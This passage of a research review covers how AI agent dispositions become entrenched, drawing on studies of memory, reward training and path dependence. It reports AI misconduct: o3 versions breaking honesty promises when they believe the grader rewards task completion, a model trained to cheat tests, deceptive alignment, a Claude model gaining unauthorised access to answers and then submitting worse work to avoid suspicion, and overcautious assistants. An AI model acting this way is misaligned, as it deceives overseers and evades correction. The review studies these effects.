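Another way to test a memory is to leave it unchanged and give the agent a task where the suspected false rule leads to the wrong answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. In one test, the memory held six film reviews, and every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The model then had to judge either a negative review with the tag or a positive one without it. A model that had learned to judge the reviews themselves would be right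 in both cases, while one that had learned to follow the tag would be wrong in both.

Their method, FAME, looks for the false rule in the network's hidden states before the model answers. It leaves out one stored example at a time and calculates

drift = average of (state with the changed question − state with the left-out question)

The remaining examples are the same in both states, so the difference comes from the question. FAME then checks whether the state has moved in the expected direction. For a negative review with the tag, it should move towards "negative". For a task where the same skill still applies, such as judging tweets instead of film reviews, it should barely move.

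The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of false memory gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound case. Random guessing would give 0.5. In controlled tests with a small Llama model, FAME scored between 0.76 and 0.97, while the model's confidence in its answer scored between 0.50 and 0.68. On harder tests in mathematics, programming and reasoning, FAME scored between 0.72 and 0.86.

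So the model was often as confident when it followed a false rule as when it was right. A wrong answer to a well-chosen question can still expose the rule, and developers without access to the hidden states have to rely on such questions. Tran and colleagues also found that the model followed a misleading pattern more often when it retrieved more examples of it. However, they wrote the memories themselves, so the benchmark can show that a memory misleads a model but not that early experience produced the memory.

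### Missing evidence or unused evidence?

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) let one agent gather experience and another continue from it. This lets them tell whether an agent lacked evidence or failed to use it.

The environments are sequences of small games with a hidden regularity. In one, an agent plays ten games in a row of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 592, 781 or 926. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started every game with the same general search instead of trying earlier answers. In a similar sequence with a wider range, Gemini noted that all nine previous answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365.

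To compare two agents, the researchers do two runs of the sequence, each time switching agents partway through and passing on the full history. If different agents start the runs but the same agent finishes both, any difference in its later reward comes from the quality of the experience it inherited. If the same agent starts both runs but different agents finish them, the difference comes from how well the finishing agents use that experience.

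Researchers compared two versions of Qwen3-8B in the number game, one trained on whole sequences of related games and the other on single games. Later rewards were 0.7% to 17.4% higher when a model inherited the sequence-trained model's experience, and 13.0% to 30.1% higher when the sequence-trained model finished the sequence. Its advantage in this game therefore came more from how it used evidence than from the evidence it gathered, though the balance differed in other games.

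A developer could do the same with the invoice assistant by giving it the history of a copy that had tried both tools many times. If the assistant then chose B, it had previously lacked evidence. If it still chose A, more exploration would not have been enough to change its choice.

### Measuring how much evidence reverses the habit

A reversal test checks whether a habit is locked in by giving the agent evidence against it and measuring how much evidence the agent needs before the habit changes. The tests above don't show this directly, because lock-in depends on how the agent responds to further experience.

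Several studies have measured something similar by changing the environment. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) made each simulated agent's established habit harmful after 300 steps. All 150 agents that could revise their habits did so, after a median of 152 steps. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents call commands that have stopped working. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A low count can be misleading because some models made fewer of these calls only by giving up early.

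In those tests, the habit was right until the environment changed. If an early accident misled the agent, the habit was wrong from the start, so a test for early lock-in should leave the tools as they are and change only what the agent knows. For the invoice assistant, it could work like this:

1. Start many copies, make them all try B once, and randomly assign a success or a failure.
2. Let them work normally until their choice of tool has been stable for some time.
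3. Save each copy and make several forks. Let one continue normally, and give the others 5, 10, 20 or 40 real results from B.
4. Let each fork choose a tool for several new invoices, without saving anything from these trials.
5. Record the smallest number of results after which it usually chooses B.

The fork that continues normally tests for lock-in. If it returns to B without help, the early failure only caused a delay. The other forks show what it would take to correct the habit. Another group should receive the same number of irrelevant records, in case interruption alone makes the assistant reconsider.

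The number of results should be compared with the number a sensible agent would need, since such an agent also needs more evidence after a bad start. Suppose A has worked on 40 of 50 mornings, and the assistant began by treating every success rate as equally likely. A's expected success rate is then 41/52, or 79%. The table shows how many successes in a row B would need before its expected rate exceeded A's.

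| B's first result | Further successes needed |
|---|---|
| Success | 2 |
| No trial | 3 |
| Failure | 7 |

An assistant that switches after seven successes has given the early failure the right weight. One that needs 40 has given it far too much, and one that never switches during the test appears to be locked in.

The researcher should report each copy's results as well as the average. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices, 32 times on a task where the better of two options changed. On average, Centaur shifted weakly towards the option that had become better, but in some runs it never shifted.

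A second test of the copies that switched can show whether the change lasts once the supplied results have dropped out of their context. If they go back to A, the evidence changed their choices temporarily but left the source of the habit, such as an old note, in place.

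## Which dispositions become entrenched

A disposition is a general tendency, such as caution, honesty or reward-seeking, that shows across many tasks. It is broader than a single habit like a preference for tool A. An entrenched disposition can therefore affect work unrelated to the events that produced it.

Several features might make one disposition outlast another.

| What might make it last | Example | Evidence |
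|---|---|---|
| It prevents the experience that would correct it | Avoiding a tool after one failure | Proofs for simple learners and experiments with edited notes |
| It earns reward in many settings | Trying to please whatever scores the work | Toy models, and conflicting results from language models |
| It fits into a short rule | "B is unreliable, use A" | Mixed |
| It leads the agent to protect it | Hiding a habit from reviewers | Mostly argument |

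A short rule is easy to store, copy and apply, but agents don't always follow it. False lessons misled some models in Nakayashiki's experiment and one of the agents on the island, while the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study often ignored theirs.

### Why caution is hard to unlearn

Suppose the invoice assistant can pay a routine bill directly or ask its user first. Paying directly causes a problem 5% of the time, but the user can fix each problem in a minute, and paying directly saves far more time than the fixes take. If a single problem is enough to make the assistant ask about every later bill, 92% of copies will have stopped paying directly by the fiftieth bill (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

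An assistant that always asks before paying never learns how rarely paying without asking goes wrong. The hot stove effect therefore makes excessive caution more likely to last than excessive boldness.

When each copy in this example becomes cautious depends on chance, but nearly all of them eventually do because they follow the rule "stop after one problem". So even if many copies share a disposition, accidents may have triggered it in each of them.

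Such caution is sometimes justified. If 5% of direct payments went to a fraudster and couldn't be recovered, the assistant would be right to ask.

### Traits that spread alongside success

Avoidance becomes entrenched through the evidence an agent collects. Reward training can spread a disposition differently, by making some kinds of attempt more common than others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes under natural selection.

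In the simplest case, each round of training makes every attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward. The share of attempts with a given trait then changes by

change in share = p(1 − p) × g / average reward

p is the current share of attempts with the trait, and g is the average reward of those attempts minus the average reward of attempts without it. p(1 − p) × g is the covariance between the trait and the reward.

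Suppose the invoice assistant writes a friendly greeting in 10% of its attempts. It succeeds in 80% of attempts with a greeting and 60% of those without, so its average reward is 0.62. One round of training raises the share of attempts with a greeting by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.62, or 2.9 percentage points.

The greeting may not have contributed to the extra successes. Perhaps the assistant tends to write one in the same attempts in which it checks the totals, and the checking produces the successes. The equation gives the same result either way, so a useless trait can become more common because it tends to occur with a useful one.

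*Trait Hitchhiking* illustrates this with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had an unrewarded trait that correlated with this quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation tracked both changes closely.

The trait could not spread when none of the available actions had it, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar argument about motivations. Training can reward only behaviour the model produces, so the model's early tendencies limit which behaviours later training can reinforce.

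### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, such as a program that runs tests on its code. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can also earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking, by learning good habits for each task without considering the grader.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out which of the two wins. In each environment, meaning each type of training task, the model sometimes reasons about reward and otherwise relies on local skill, which consists of habits that work there but may not carry over to other environments:

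expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. Training can raise all three.

Suppose p starts at 1%, R at 0.6 and L at 0.4. If everything is equally easy to learn, training in a single environment pushes the logits of p and L upward at these rates:

push on reward-seeking = p(1 − p) × (R − L) = 0.002

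push on local skill = (1 − p) × L(1 − L) = 0.24

Training pushes local skill about 120 times as strongly, because the model practises it in 99% of attempts. Local skill will probably catch up with R while reward-seeking is still rare. After that, reasoning about reward brings no advantage, so training stops favouring it.

Now suppose there are many environments, and a tendency to reason about reward (reward-seeking) carries over fully from each to all the others. The pushes toward reward-seeking then add up, while local skill has to develop separately in each environment. With 120 environments, the starting push toward reward-seeking equals the starting push toward local skill. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the two are equal at about 1,200 environments.

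Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, which differed in starting conditions and similarity, showed the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it took to dominate. *Physics of RL* reports that the boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It similarly predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments.

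The toy model makes the strong assumptions that every attempt is one of two kinds and that local skill doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. If local skill did help, reward-seeking would spread more easily. But reward-seeking isn't the only thing that carries over between environments. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic does too, so varied training should also favour ordinary reasoning skills.

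Another reader suggested that a drive specific to one kind of task might make the best strategies for that task easier to find. If so, task-specific drives could become entrenched instead of general ones, even when training is varied. This depends on how well each tendency carries over to other tasks, which researchers would have to measure in language models.

### How one model came to side with its grader

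Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

Ordinary tests can't separate a model that wants to help its user from one that wants to please the grader, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore made the two disagree:

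1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is siding with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. The documents also had to describe both preferences, because in early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

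To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to o3 with 14 sets of coding tasks and three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was stronger in some sets of tasks than in others.

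In another test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the early version believed that the grader wanted the task finished, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled. In the late version, the same belief multiplied the odds by 68. But the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character.

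Reading the models' reasoning would not have clearly revealed the change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both versions openly discussed the grader at similar rates, in 30–32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

Training a model on one bad habit can also strengthen a more general disposition. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

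The effect doesn't seem to be universal, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no increase. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed, but the finding shows that such training doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

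The o3 results also show a disposition growing, but they don't show whether it became locked in. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to keep training the late version with rewards that favour a different disposition and see whether its sensitivity to the grader falls.

### Why further training may not remove it

Suppose a program scores the invoice assistant's spreadsheets by comparing only the totals. One copy of the assistant tries to get every figure right, while another tries to pass the program's check. Both earn full reward as long as the totals match, so training does not favor the first.

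A developer who notices errors in the individual figures could extend the check to cover them, but the second copy might then learn only what the new check covers. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that adding more varied examples, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal, may not correct reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker gets those examples right too.

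Reward-seeking would then last for much the same reason as avoidance, since neither produces the evidence that would correct it. The overcautious assistant avoids payments, so it never learns which ones are safe, and the reward-seeker never gets a low score that training could use to correct it. This holds only if the reward-seeker is good at guessing what the grader wants. When it guesses wrong, it loses reward, and training can weaken the disposition.

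An agent might also protect a disposition deliberately. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. A model of the second kind would behave well during training so that training doesn't change it. Researchers call the extreme case deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly until it is no longer under training pressure.

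There is some evidence that models conceal what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows a model hiding a single act. We would need much more evidence to show that a model had preserved a disposition through training by hiding it.

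### High and low path dependence

If a trained model turns out to be reward-seeking, its developer will want to know whether another run would have gone differently. Alignment researchers, including Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, have debated this question in terms of path dependence. Path dependence is high if training runs that differ only in data order or random seed can produce models with different dispositions, and low if such runs produce models with similar ones.

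| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What tests of one model show about the next run | Little | A good deal, if the training method stays the same |
| How to respond to a bad disposition | Another run may avoid it | The developer has to change the rewards, data or model |
| Whether early training matters | It can settle the outcome | Later training mostly overrides it |

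If path dependence is high, the risk of deceptive alignment may depend heavily on whether a model acquires good aims before it understands how its training works. This timing matters less if path dependence is low, and the greater concern is then which kind of model the training process as a whole tends to produce.

Strong selection reduces the role of accident. In the greeting example, attempts with the trait earned 0.8 and the others 0.6. If those figures stay fixed, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A model that shows the trait in 1% of attempts reaches 99% after 32 rounds, and a model that starts at 30% reaches it after 19. Early luck might explain the second model's head start, but both models end up with the trait because it earns more.

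Chance matters more when selection is weak. If the rewards are 0.61 and 0.60, the better-rewarded disposition takes 556 rounds to grow from 1% to 99%, which leaves plenty of time for random events to change the outcome. In the toy model of reward-seeking, a rare tendency can also lose its advantage before it has spread. Two runs with identical rewards may then differ permanently because they started with different amounts of that tendency.

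*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls one way that dispositions become entrenched "rich-get-richer dynamics". The group studies how a model's dispositions at the start of heavy reinforcement learning affect the outcome. By the Price equation, if two traits are equally useful, one with a share of 10% gains almost nine times as much in the first round as one with a share of 1%.

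Selection can also favour a behaviour without determining the motivation behind it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motivations that training favours equally. A model motivated by high scores may behave identically throughout training to one motivated by avoiding modification. The model's starting tendencies or chance may then determine which motivation it has. The difference would matter once the grader was gone, because the two models might then behave differently.

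*Fitness-Seekers* also considers it far from certain that any member of this family will arise. One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in that setting. A model that exploits the grader is then following instructions, so an obedient model can earn nearly as much reward as one that cares only about its score.

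### Sixty runs from the same start

The direct way to measure path dependence is to repeat training with different seeds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, did this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Each run used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. The model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and GRPO trained it using that score as the reward.

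All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one kind expressed love for the universe, another spoke like a loyal party member, and another praised its own work as "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model had always identified itself as Qwen, but afterwards its versions called themselves a range of names, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

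Half the runs used one wording of the request for a score and half used another, so wording could explain part of the variety between runs. But the runs within each half started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so random choices made during training probably caused the differences among them.

This setup resembles Pólya's urn more than ordinary training does. The same weights produce both the answers and the scores, so a change in one can affect the other, and no outside standard makes the runs converge. In the coin-collecting game Invest, by contrast, the game fixed the rewards, and all five agents learned nearly the same routine.

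The two experiments also differ in almost every other respect, so comparing them can't show how much a fixed reward reduces path dependence. Repeating Zhong's 60 runs with one unchanging outside grader could test this. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and some of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims about feelings are hard to interpret.

The study of o3 covered only one run, so it can't show where that model lies between high and low path dependence. Finding out would require several runs from different seeds.

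### Beliefs that accumulate in memory

Thorough testing before release may not show how a model will behave after months of work. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that agents will need lasting memory because a worker who can't learn on the job is of little use. Their memories will hold useful facts, such as which folder a report belongs in, but could also hold conclusions such as "LLM agents are a type of person".

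Such a belief can change how an agent acts without changing its stated values. An agent that values being honest and harmless to people will apply those values quite differently once it decides that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

Developers could try to block learning that affects an agent's values, but Herd doubts that they can separate it neatly from the learning that makes the agent useful. The invoice assistant's rule about tool B seems purely practical. So does "the user gets annoyed when I report small discrepancies", but that rule could gradually make the assistant less honest.

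Herd suggests that an agent reflecting on its own beliefs and values might make them more consistent until they stop changing, a process called "value crystallization". Herd doesn't claim to know whether the result would depend heavily on the path the agent took or be predictable from the starting model, or whether it would be good or bad.

The evidence in the essay is thin. Herd mentions ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long conversations between language models that drifted into radical statements. Herd had not examined these reports closely, and wrote that no agent yet had the kind of self-directed memory the essay discusses. The agents on the island later managed their own notes, but that experiment didn't examine their values.

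In a comment on the essay, a reader called plex said that learning of this kind is one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd was less pessimistic. He argued that aligning the language model still helps because an agent with memory relies on it, and that the rest might be fairly easy if developers addressed the agent's goals before they became fixed.

In another reply, the writer gwern wrote that ChatGPT seemed to know something from another session either completely or not at all, which suggested that it was looking up stored text rather than being retrained for each user. A belief about values stored this way affects the agent only when a search retrieves it. A developer could delete the entry without retraining the model, but might not notice it, because the agent would behave normally on every task that didn't bring it up.

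Herd proposed testing the idea in simple text-based worlds, where an agent needs little skill to form new beliefs. The method used on the island would suit this test well. Researchers could give copies of an agent different early experiences, let them keep notes for a long time, and then test how they behave with and without the notes that seem relevant to their values.

### Whether good conduct lasts

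Anything that can entrench a bad disposition can also entrench a good one. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people) broadly improved a model's conduct. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models because OpenAI had not released the details of its training data.

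Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each. The model then showed more of the intended traits in subject areas it had not trained on, did better on other alignment tests, and resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

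Resisting a bad prompt is only a partial test of durability, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Later training does, and the Price equation can illustrate the possible effect. Suppose a model is honest in 90% of its attempts, and on a new task honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and dishonest ones 0.7. If training again makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, honesty falls below 50% after 15 rounds. A model that started out honest 99% of the time would take 30 rounds, so starting with a tenth of the dishonesty only doubles the delay.

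Later training is unlikely to reinforce dishonesty if the model is almost never dishonest to begin with. Samyani and Jozdien's training involved 51,200 attempts. If a model were dishonest in one attempt per million, a later run of that length would have only a 5% chance of containing a dishonest attempt to reinforce. The same premature convergence can keep an agent using the worse of two tools, but here the developer would want it.

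Such protection could still fail, because training on one task changes behaviour on others. The version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on tests also became more responsive to graders in general, and a model could become less honest in the same indirect way. Dispositions that seem stable within a conversation can also be temporary. Refusals carry over from one answer to the next more strongly than factual errors do, but they can fade after a few unrelated questions.

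Good conduct may also depend on what a model believes its grader rewards. The late version of o3 kept 91% of its promises when it believed honesty earned reward, but 13% when it believed finishing the task earned reward. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier study in which training against misconduct generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This fits the idea that such training sometimes teaches a model what the grader rewards without changing its reasons for behaving well.

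A proper test of durability would put copies of a model through a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning, with some trained on good conduct before the run, some after it, and some not at all. Every copy would then get the same further training on tasks that reward misconduct, and the researchers would record how much of this training it took to change each copy's conduct. They would also need to vary what the copies believed about the grader. Otherwise, they could mistake a model that had only learned when honesty is rewarded for one that had become honest.
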